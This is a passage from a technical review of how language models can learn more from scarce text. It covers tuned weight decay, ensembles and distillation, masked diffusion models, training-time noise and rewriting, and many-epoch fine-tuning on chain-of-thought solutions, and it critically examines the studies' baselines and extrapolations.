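The team next tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. Starting from a reasonable guess, they changed one setting at a time by one step, for example by doubling the number of epochs. They moved to any combination that did better, and stopped when no single change helped. These are the best settings for 200 million tokens:

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best epochs with tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
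|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

Stronger weight decay doubled the useful number of epochs at every size, and the loss now fell steadily as models grew. The four results fit the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, and at 1.4 billion parameters the curve gives 3.47. This agrees with theoretical work on regression, which predicts that double descent disappears when regularization is strong enough for each model size. It also fits the finding of Lovelace and colleagues that ten times the usual weight decay cut their penalty for repetition by about 70%.

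The settings did not carry over from one model size to another. When the team used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, the loss no longer fell with each increase in parameters. A developer who tunes only a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that larger models learn less from scarce text. With strong weight decay, the loss also falls more slowly for much of the run and drops below that of an ordinary run only near the end, so a short trial can be misleading too.

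When the text grew in proportion to the model, though, the best settings stayed at about 16 epochs and a weight decay of 0.8. The smallest model in the table had 1.3 unique tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, found that about four epochs were best with 2.5 tokens per parameter, even though more text per parameter should have allowed more repetition. The two studies differed in other ways, but the fourfold difference in epochs suggests that much of the earlier four-epoch limit came from the training method.

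### Averaging models that overfit

Besides training a single larger model, Kim and colleagues used extra compute to train several models of the same size separately and average their logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The models in such an ensemble differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, and either difference alone gave most of the benefit.

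An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the value that a single model would approach at unlimited size. As the ensemble grew, its loss approached a limit of 3.34, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of models.

The members in that test used the best settings for a single model, although other settings work better for an ensemble. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay made each member worse but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. One of these members has a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of the same size, while eight together reach 3.32. This matches the 1/K rule, since one member is 0.44 above the limit and an eighth of that is about 0.05.

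Kim and colleagues take their explanation from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li. Many examples contain several clues, any one of which is enough for a good prediction, and a single model tends to learn only one of them. Separately trained models happen to learn different clues, so their average uses more of them. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one system, which beat a single model by only 0.02. The benefit therefore seems to depend on training the models separately, rather than on having more parameters.

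Using larger ensemble members can be combined with using more of them. For each of the four model sizes, the team estimated the loss with an unlimited number of members, then extended those four estimates to unlimited model size. This gave an estimated loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about 1 billion tokens, to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit of strong weight decay without an ensemble. Both comparisons use the standard recipe at its best model size and number of epochs, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition.

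### What a fitted limit is worth

The limits are extrapolated from fitted curves rather than measured directly. Each is the constant that remains when a curve's other term shrinks to zero. Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to four model sizes, so the fit is a weak test of the curve's shape. The figure of 3.17 is even less certain because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves.

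Repeating the single-model fit with different random seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02, and fitting an ensemble's curve to four members instead of eight hardly changed the ensemble's limit. The team did not test the combined limit in this way, and they advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates.

The best single model actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a data efficiency of 2.09. An ensemble of five such models reached 3.75. Most of the reported gain is therefore measured, and only the step from 3.75 to 5.17 depends on extrapolation. An error of 0.02 in the final limit would change the 5.17 figure by about 7%.

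The gains also appeared on three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning, which the team ran only after choosing their methods by held-out loss. The best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model trained with ordinary weight decay.

### Why averaging reduces late overfitting

An ensemble improves when its members overfit more. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) explains this by splitting a model's error into a part that all members share and a part that differs between them.

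Suppose K models make errors e₁ to e_K on the same input, and the ensemble averages their predictions. Let S be the average squared error of one model, and let X be the average product of two different models' errors. The ensemble's squared error contains K terms of size S and K(K − 1) terms of size X, all divided by K², which simplifies to

ensemble error = X + (S − X)/K

If S is 1.0 and X is 0.4, four models together have an error of 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55. Adding more models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the error approaches 0.4.

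To see how the two parts change during training, Yang and colleagues analysed a simple learner that predicts a number. Each model mixes its inputs in its own random way and then learns how to weight the results. All models train on the same examples in the same order for many epochs. Late in training, S, the part that differs between models, grows with the square root of training time, while X levels off. The late overfitting is therefore entirely in S, and averaging K models divides it by K.

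Because overfitting is less of a risk, each ensemble member can train for longer. In some versions of the theory, the best stopping time grows in proportion to the number of members. In others it grows more slowly or stays bounded, depending on how much the answer relies on rare features of the data. This may explain why the Stanford ensembles did best with twice as many epochs per member.

X remains because all the models learned from the same examples, so adding more models to the ensemble cannot remove it. In the theory, it shrinks only when the dataset grows. An ensemble can therefore learn more from a text than one model does, but the text still limits how much it can learn.

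S grows according to this formula only when a model has exactly as many parameters as training examples and the examples contain no noise. Language models also use a different loss, for which the 1/K rule is an approximation. The theory explains the pattern in the language-model results better than it predicts their size.

The same team trained small language models on 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, but it rose less for ensembles. With 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide trained with the same compute.

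### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation per prediction as a single member. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains a new model on the output of existing ones. They had the ensemble's members generate text without a prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on the mixture. The best mixture had nine generated tokens for every real one, and the model processed about 33 billion tokens in total.

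The distilled model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain while being eight times smaller. It also beat the 3.43 that a single model without distillation would approach at unlimited size. Its best weight decay was the usual 0.1, perhaps because the generated text itself reduced overfitting.

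Distillation even worked with a single model as the teacher. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a new model of the same size, which reached 3.44 when trained on equal parts real and generated text. With generated text alone, the new model reached only 4.07, worse than its teacher. The teacher had trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so the improvement shows that ordinary training had left some useful information in them unused.

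### A 17.5-fold gain on mathematical text

The largest figure in the 2025 version of the study concerns further training of an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The team used 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages, then tested the model on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, one epoch, usual settings | 30.6% |
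| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with smaller batches and four epochs | 35.8% |
| Four such models averaged | 40.4% |
| Eight such models averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, one epoch, usual batches | 39.2% |

The reported data efficiency of 17.5 compares the eight averaged models with the single model in the last row. That baseline is weaker than the one used for the 5.17 figure. The team tuned its learning rate but did not train it for more epochs or with smaller batches. Smaller batches had added almost four points on the small dataset. The team also did not average several models trained on all 73 billion tokens. A better-tuned run on the full collection would probably have scored higher and lowered the ratio. Kim and colleagues left the 17.5 result out of the abstract and main text of their 2026 conference paper.

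The experiment is still useful because it starts from a model that developers use. The four averaged models processed 64 billion tokens in total, fewer than the baseline, and still scored higher. Averaging the parameters of eight models, instead of their predictions, gave an even higher score of 41.3% and produced a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. Parameter averaging fails for models trained from scratch, whose averaged parameters scored close to guessing. It probably works here because all eight models started from the same parameters. Stronger weight decay did not help in this experiment.

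### The Slowrun contest and q0

The research group Q Labs set up an open contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in which entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest held-out loss wins. In March 2026, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard baseline trained on 1 billion tokens, which is a tenfold data efficiency.

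Training every member of an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) instead collects many models from a few long runs. Every two epochs, training lowers the learning rate so that the model settles, saves a copy, and raises the rate again so that the next copy differs somewhat. After the first few copies, each new one also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. *q0* then uses a small held-out sample to choose how much weight each copy gets in the average. When eight copies were selected this way, only two were among the eight that did best on their own, because a weaker copy can correct errors that the stronger ones share.

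The baseline for q0, a conventional ensemble of eight models trained for 32 epochs each (256 in total), reached a loss of 3.048. With the same total, q0 reached 3.003, and it matched the baseline after about 56 epochs. Without the step in which each copy learns from the previous one, q0's loss after 256 epochs was 3.028, so that step accounted for more than half of q0's improvement over the baseline.

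The headline data efficiency of 12.9 uses a different baseline, a reference curve of runs with nanochat, a public program for training small language models. The curve shows how many tokens nanochat needs to reach a given loss. The same method gives these values for the team's other runs on 100 million tokens:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Held-out loss | Data efficiency against nanochat |
|---|---|---|
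| nanochat reference | 4.732 | 1 |
| One model, one epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, four epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight models, 32 epochs each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The team's model already has a data efficiency of 2.3 after one epoch because its design and settings suit a small dataset better than nanochat's do. Compared with the conventional ensemble, the longest q0 run is equivalent to training on only about 29% more text, and it used nearly four times as many epochs. The loss on the reference curve also falls by only 0.08 from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens, so a small improvement in loss adds several points to the data efficiency.

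On the three tests the Stanford team used, the average score rose from 64.4% for the conventional ensemble to 66.0% for the longest q0 run. The standard error on each test was at least one percentage point, so the improvement is uncertain.

Ensembles need many epochs of training before they outperform a single model. With a total of four epochs, training one model for all four gave a loss of 3.365, while training four models for one epoch each gave 3.687. The best result, 3.326, came from training one model and averaging four copies saved during the last epoch.

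### From 200 million tokens to 10 trillion

A dataset of 200 million tokens is tiny. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, 75,000 times as many, and methods that help when text is scarce may do little at that scale.

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a data efficiency of more than 5 each time. For each recipe, they fitted the curve L = E + A/U^α, where U is the number of unique tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. Across the recipes, α ranged only from 0.23 to 0.24 and E from 1.89 to 1.96. If two recipes had exactly the same α and E, one would need a fixed multiple of the other's text to reach the same loss at every scale. Because the fitted values are similar, the team expect the gain to persist with larger datasets.

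The fits allow a fivefold gain at the scale of leading models but can't establish one. The team trained the standard recipe on at most 1.6 billion tokens, but that recipe would need about 2 billion to match the best recipe on 400 million. Even the second-smallest comparison therefore requires extrapolating the baseline's curve. Extrapolation is less reliable for far larger datasets. With α at 0.235, the curves for the two recipes would be less than 0.05 nats apart at 10 trillion tokens. The fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, which is enough to erase that gap or more than double it.

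The compute required is another obstacle. The best ensemble used five models, each with seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, each model would need 70 trillion parameters for 10 trillion unique tokens. Training all five for 16 epochs would take about 3 × 10^29 operations, more than 500,000 times as many as training Chinchilla took.

Developers, by contrast, currently train models with far more tokens than parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In the Stanford experiments, the best weight decay fell as the number of tokens per parameter grew, so strong weight decay would probably do little for such a model. Averaging may be more widely useful, since it helped in the mathematics experiment, where weight decay did not.

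## Repeating the same text in a changed form

In most of the experiments so far, the model faced the same prediction problems on every pass. Once a model has memorized the answers, it learns little more from repeating the problems. Several teams have therefore created new problems from the same text by hiding some of the words, reversing the word order, splitting the words into different tokens, or having another model rewrite the passage.

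### Filling in hidden words

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from the tokens before it. A passage of ten tokens gives it the same ten problems in every epoch. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens. For each passage, the training procedure picks a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. In "the cat sat on the mat", one epoch might hide "cat" and "mat", and the next might hide "sat" and "on". A ten-token passage has 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of hidden and visible tokens, so the model rarely gets the same problem twice.

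The loss for a passage is

−(1/r) × (sum of ln p over the hidden tokens)

where p is again the probability of the correct token. Dividing by r makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when r is low. To write text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

Training hides only half of the tokens on average, so a diffusion model gets about half as many predictions to learn from in each pass as an ordinary model gets. Its loss is also an upper bound on the value that should be compared with an ordinary model's loss, so if the two losses are nearly equal, the diffusion model may be slightly better.

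### The 2025 comparisons

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, by a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the best model size for a single pass, the diffusion model had a much higher loss than the autoregressive model (10.65 against 7.07). After many passes, the best diffusion model had the lower loss. It reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50, but it used about 29 times as much compute.

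The team fitted the 2023 effective-data formula to both kinds of model. The constant k, which sets how slowly repeats lose their value, was 513 for diffusion models and 32 for ordinary ones. (A table in the same paper gives 494 and 31.) With the first pair, 100 epochs on the same data are worth about 91 passes over fresh data for a diffusion model and about 31 for an ordinary one. Each constant compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, so the high k for diffusion shows that repeats keep much of their value but doesn't measure how well the model predicts. The formula explained 98% of the variation in loss for diffusion models but only 76% for ordinary ones, probably because many of the ordinary models overfitted, which the formula cannot represent.

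In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used larger models and more text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and all 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens scored about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. With much more unique text, the ordinary models stayed ahead to the end of training. When 1 billion unique tokens were repeated 96 times, increasing model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters made the ordinary models worse and the diffusion models better.

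In the longest of these runs, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for an ordinary model. Guessing gives 25% on both. The team also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one early in training on one coding test, but only near the end on another.

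Much of this evidence consists of test scores, which Ni and colleagues prefer to held-out loss because a model can keep getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones after it overfits. They trained an ordinary model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tracked its loss on the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Once the model overfitted, both losses rose, but the loss on wrong answers rose faster.

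Diffusion models overfit too, only later. The same group's scaling study, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), fitted a law to more than 20,000 runs and found that the number of epochs before the loss rises grows roughly as

U^0.39 / N^0.55

The law predicts that ten times as much unique text allows about 2.5 times as many epochs, while a model ten times larger cuts the number by a factor of about 3.5. For 100 million unique tokens, it gives 175 epochs at 400 million parameters and 105 at 1 billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model of 664 million parameters on that much text. Its loss was lowest at epoch 141, which fits the law well. The law's most quoted prediction, nearly 1,100 epochs for a 10-billion-parameter model with a trillion unique tokens, is far outside the tested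 range. The researchers who fitted the law warn that it tends to recommend too many epochs and too small a model.

### What it costs to reach the crossing

Diffusion models start out behind, so the compute needed to overtake an ordinary model matters as much as the final loss. From its two fitted laws, the Carnegie Mellon team derived the compute at which they cross, which is about

C = 192 × U^2.17 operations

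For 100 million unique tokens, this is about 5 × 10^19 operations, some 16,000 times what a compute-optimal single pass over the same text would take. For a trillion unique tokens, it is about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly 40,000 times what training Chinchilla took. The formula is based on runs with at most 100 million unique tokens, so the trillion-token figure is a very large extrapolation.

The formula also seems too pessimistic for larger datasets. For 1 billion unique tokens, it predicts that a diffusion model needs about 7 × 10^21 operations to overtake an ordinary one, but in the experiments of Ni and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model had overtaken an ordinary model of the same size before 6 × 10^20. The two teams measured different things, though. The formula comes from a law in which extra epochs never harm an ordinary model, whereas Ni and colleagues trained both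 models equally long, well past the point where the ordinary one had begun to overfit, which made it easier for the diffusion model to overtake it early.

Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need at least 100 times more training compute than ordinary ones to reach their best performance, because they need more passes over the data. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a small test on 50 million tokens of simple stories, in which diffusion training took only 4.7% longer than ordinary training for the same number of steps. The ordinary model began to overfit after fewer than five epochs, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended during the seventh. Ni and colleagues also calculate that a diffusion model takes 16 to 4,700 times more operations to generate text than an ordinary model if it uses one step per token,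 although a computer can do many of these operations at once.

### Does the gain come from diffusion?

If diffusion models gain from the variety of problems, an ordinary model should also gain from equally varied training. The Carnegie Mellon team tested this by hiding some of an ordinary model's input tokens or randomly disabling some of its attention. Neither lowered the loss, but these models trained for only 50 epochs, while the diffusion model they were compared with trained for 500. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input tokens helped an ordinary model but left it well behind diffusion. The Carnegie Mellon team got better results by changing the order of the tokens. They trained models of 278 million parameters on up to 16 orders, from strict left to right to heavily scrambled, and tested them left to right. The loss fell as the number of orders grew, and with 16 it came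 close to that of diffusion.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, separated the effect of hiding input tokens from the rest of the diffusion method. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six language tasks. An ordinary next-token model scored 46.8%. A next-token model trained with input tokens hidden at random rates, as in diffusion, scored 48.0%, and the full diffusion model scored 48.1%. The last two models also had nearly identical held-out losses. Predicting in any order and using the text on both sides therefore added almost no benefit in this experiment.

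Dropout worked better than hiding tokens. An ordinary model with 10% dropout in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, scored 51.3%, and one with a weight decay of 0.5 scored 50.0%. Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, but their models still did worse than diffusion models. They used one unique token per parameter, while Gao and colleagues used five, which may explain some of the disagreement.

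The most direct test is the one by Xu and colleagues, who noticed that both of the main 2025 comparisons had kept weight decay at the usual 0.1. They repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens of web text, first with that setting and then with the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues had found best for ordinary models. These are the held-out losses:

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
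|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The first two rows reproduce the reported advantage of diffusion, but it disappears in the last two, where the ordinary models reach their results in 16 to 32 epochs instead of several hundred. Most of the advantage came from comparing diffusion with ordinary models whose settings suited a single pass over the data.

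The team raised weight decay for both kinds of model but tuned the learning rate only for the ordinary ones, where it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.001 and 0.003. The diffusion models may therefore have more to gain from further tuning. The ordinary models' lead in loss also shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models get larger, and the true gap may be smaller still because the diffusion loss is an upper bound. A well-tuned diffusion model could still win at larger sizes, but it would have to win by enough to justify many times the compute, and nobody in these studies has shown that.

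### Noise on top of strong weight decay

Xu and colleagues tested whether hiding tokens still helps when weight decay is strong. At each step, they gave an ordinary model two versions of every passage, one intact and one with a random share of its tokens hidden, up to half. They added the loss on the second version to the loss on the first with a weight of 0.4. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the held-out loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and it did so for all five random seeds at every size. It also lowered the loss on a collection of code for which the team had not tuned any settings.

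Their explanation is that a passage often contains accidental details, such as a rare name, that a model can use to identify the passage and reproduce what came next. If training sometimes hides the detail, the model has to rely on patterns that also hold elsewhere. They proved this for a simplified model of text. In the language models, the largest improvements often came after unusual context such as rare names, fragments of words or mixed scripts, even when the next token was common.

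Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The estimate compares fitted limits for models of unlimited size, and the measured gain is smaller. On their curve for 100 million tokens, an improvement of 0.03 nats corresponds to only about a tenth more text. One of the headline test results, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's 10-point gain on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is also weak because the score rose from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

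Other changes to the training text may work better than hiding words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several on an ordinary model with 150 million parameters and 75 million unique tokens. They tested every model on normal text, left to right:

| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
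|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Move the middle of half the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict two to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Replacing tokens with random ones worked better than hiding them, perhaps because the model has to work out for itself which tokens are wrong. Predicting further ahead helped only when used in moderation. It lowered the loss when about 64% of passages still had the next token as the target, but not when all five distances were equally likely.

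The benefits of the changes did not simply add up when the changes were combined. Replacing 15% of tokens and predicting further ahead each worked well alone, but together they gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than the unchanged model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the replacements remove nearby words that the model would use to predict a more distant one. Part of this conflict was temporary, however. They measured these losses before the final stage of training, in which the learning rate falls. After that stage, the loss for this pair was 3.909. The best combination reached 3.792 and the unchanged model 4.000.

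All of these models had a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, and Chen and colleagues did not test a strong one. Their best combination lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. Xu and colleagues had lowered the loss of their 140-million-parameter model by 0.47 nats, on a similar amount of text, by tuning weight decay and learning rate. These gains probably overlap a lot, since both methods work by making memorization harder. A developer would do well to tune weight decay first and then test how much adding noise still helps.

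### Splitting the same words differently

A milder way to vary a repeated text is to keep every letter and change only how the text is split into tokens. A tokenizer might normally split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", but "un", "happi" and "ness" spell the same word. Chai and Xiong used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the steps by which a tokenizer joins short pieces into longer ones. At a skip rate of 5%, a model gets somewhat different tokens in each epoch. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and tested them with the normal tokens.

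The varied tokens raised held-out loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one epoch and by 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight and by 0.154 with sixteen. The reduction at sixteen epochs is about twice what the 252-million-parameter model in the same study gained from training for four epochs instead of one. However, it offset only part of the increase in loss from the extra epochs. With normal tokens, going from four epochs to sixteen raised the loss by 0.218, so sixteen epochs with varied tokens still ended 0.064 above four epochs with normal ones, and in this case the developer would have done better to stop at four.

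Compared with varying the tokens throughout training, returning to normal tokens for the last fifth helped by 0.015 in runs of up to four epochs and hurt by 0.038 in runs of sixteen. The models were trained without weight decay or dropout, so, as with the other kinds of noise, varying the tokens may help less when a model already has a better defence against overfitting. The method also splits the text into more tokens, so each epoch takes slightly more compute.

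### Rewriting by another model

Noise can hide or scramble a sentence, but it doesn't restate the fact in different words. In the biography experiments, training on reworded versions of the same facts allowed a model to answer questions about what it had memorized. A second language model can write these versions.

Qin and colleagues compared rewriting with plain repetition. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times as a set of questions, a list of frequently asked questions, a table, or a mathematical or encyclopedia-style text. They trained new models for one epoch on the originals and the rewritten versions. For each method, they fitted a ceiling, the most that any amount of repeated or rewritten text could add, measured in fresh passes over the original.

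At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their formula estimates that for a model with 30 million parameters, rewriting is worth at most about 35 fresh passes and repetition about 14. For a model with 600 million parameters, the limits are 0.7 for rewriting and 4 for repetition. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, rewriting was clearly better below about 50 million parameters and repetition above about 190 million. Having less text per parameter favours rewriting, but at 600 million parameters it only made the two indistinguishable.

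This result looks worse for rewriting than earlier work, which Qin and colleagues cite as speeding up pretraining by three to ten times. But a speed-up shows that training took less compute, not how much more a model can learn from a fixed collection of text. Qin and colleagues' comparison favors rewriting by leaving out the compute spent on it, though it may also understate the benefits. They measured loss on ordinary documents, which look little like tables and lists of questions, and the rewriting model was less than three times the size of the largest model trained on its output. A stronger rewriter, or one that kept closer to the original style, might do better.

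Rewriting can also change a document's content, so training on the result is not pure repetition. The rewriting model learned from text outside the collection, and it may add an explanation, correct an error or supply a missing fact. It may also leave something out or get it wrong. When a model gains from rewritten documents, some of the gain may therefore come from the rewriter's knowledge. A fair test of repetition alone would need a rewriter trained only on the same documents. The self-distillation experiment of Kim and colleagues met that condition, but its teacher did not rephrase particular documents.

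## Fine-tuning on a few examples many times

In the pretraining experiments, repeated text was at best about as useful as fresh text. When developers fine-tune a model to reason, repeated examples can be much more useful than fresh ones. The developers train the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, which tries an approach to a problem, checks its steps, sometimes backtracks and finally states an answer. A solution can be thousands of tokens long. The loss includes only the solution's tokens, not the problem's.

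In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that, for the same number of training updates, making many passes over a few long chain-of-thought solutions worked much better than making one pass over many.

### Thirty-two epochs against one

The team started from three base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned: Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The names give their size in billions of parameters. The team drew between 200 and 51,200 solutions from a public collection that covers mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation, and trained for 1 to 256 epochs. Training updated the model after every solution, so the number of updates is the number of solutions times the number of epochs. For example, one epoch on 51,200 solutions takes as many updates as 32 epochs on 1,600.

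They tested the models on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999, using the 2024 and 2025 papers. They also used GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model attempted each AIME problem 16 times and each GPQA question four times. These are the average shares of correct answers after 51,200 updates:

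| Epochs | Solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 39% | 38% | 26% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% |

The gains stop roughly when the model has memorized its training text. Olmo3-7B's top prediction was correct for 76% of the tokens in its training solutions after one epoch, 98% after 16, and 100% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs. It is only a rough guide, because Qwen3-4B did best at 96% and had lost three points by the time it reached 99.9%.

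Meanwhile, the loss on unseen solutions rose substantially. This loss measures how well the model predicts another model's wording, so the rise doesn't show overfitting as clearly as it would in pretraining. Most problems have many correct solutions, and a model that strongly favors its own way of solving a problem will predict a different solution badly but may still reach the right answer. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell less after many epochs on 200 solutions than after the same number of updates on new ones.

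The solutions did not have to be correct. The team had the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B solve a set of mathematics problems, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 solutions with correct final answers or 400 with wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, while the one trained on correct answers scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, and a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps. Still, if the model had been learning mathematical facts from the solutions, it should have done worse with the wrong ones.

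### Learning to finish an answer

Part of the advantage comes from finishing more answers, which has little to do with reasoning. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that hit the limit normally counted as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%.

For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues counted finished and unfinished answers separately:

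| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

The score tripled, but accuracy among finished answers did not rise. After one epoch, the model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On this test, repetition may have mostly taught the model to stop and commit to an answer.

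Two things suggest that the extra epochs did more than help the model finish its answers. First, the one-epoch model probably finished easier questions more often than harder ones, so keeping the same accuracy on finished answers while finishing more of the harder questions may reflect some improvement. Second, the model also improved on AIME, where a random guess is almost never right. With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo3-7B solved 47% of the 2024 problems at least once after one epoch and 80% after 16 epochs. Unfinished attempts matter less when the model gets 16 tries, though it would still fail any hard problem it never finishes. A cleaner test would make the one-epoch model state an answer when it reaches the limit.

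### Other settings, other teams

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 solutions and used it for every run. If this biased the comparison, it favoured training for one epoch. They also updated the model after every solution and used no weight decay, both of which are less usual.

A larger experiment with ordinary batches gave the same result. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on solutions to mathematics problems, with 640 updates in every run:

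| Training | Solutions per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| 20,000 solutions, one epoch | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 solutions, eight epochs | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 solutions, eight epochs | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The second and third rows use the same compute, and repetition scores 13 points higher on both tests. The last row, which uses eight times as much compute, shows that more solutions still help if the model also trains on each one eight times. A developer therefore gains by making more than one pass, not by discarding solutions.

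Ren and colleagues also tracked the length of the answers. It rose sharply early in training, when scores were often at their lowest, then declined as scores recovered. A short run can therefore end when answers are longest, which is consistent with the unfinished answers in the other study. Repetition had a limit here too. Scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, after 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate with no decay.

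The advantage might still depend on how developers set up training. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that very small networks learned several artificial tasks with less compute when they trained on a small repeated dataset. The advantage shrank a great deal when each layer had a suitable learning rate or starting scale, so repetition was partly making up for poor settings. We don't know whether it also does this in models with billions of parameters. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned a single learning rate for the whole model, which would not reveal the effect.

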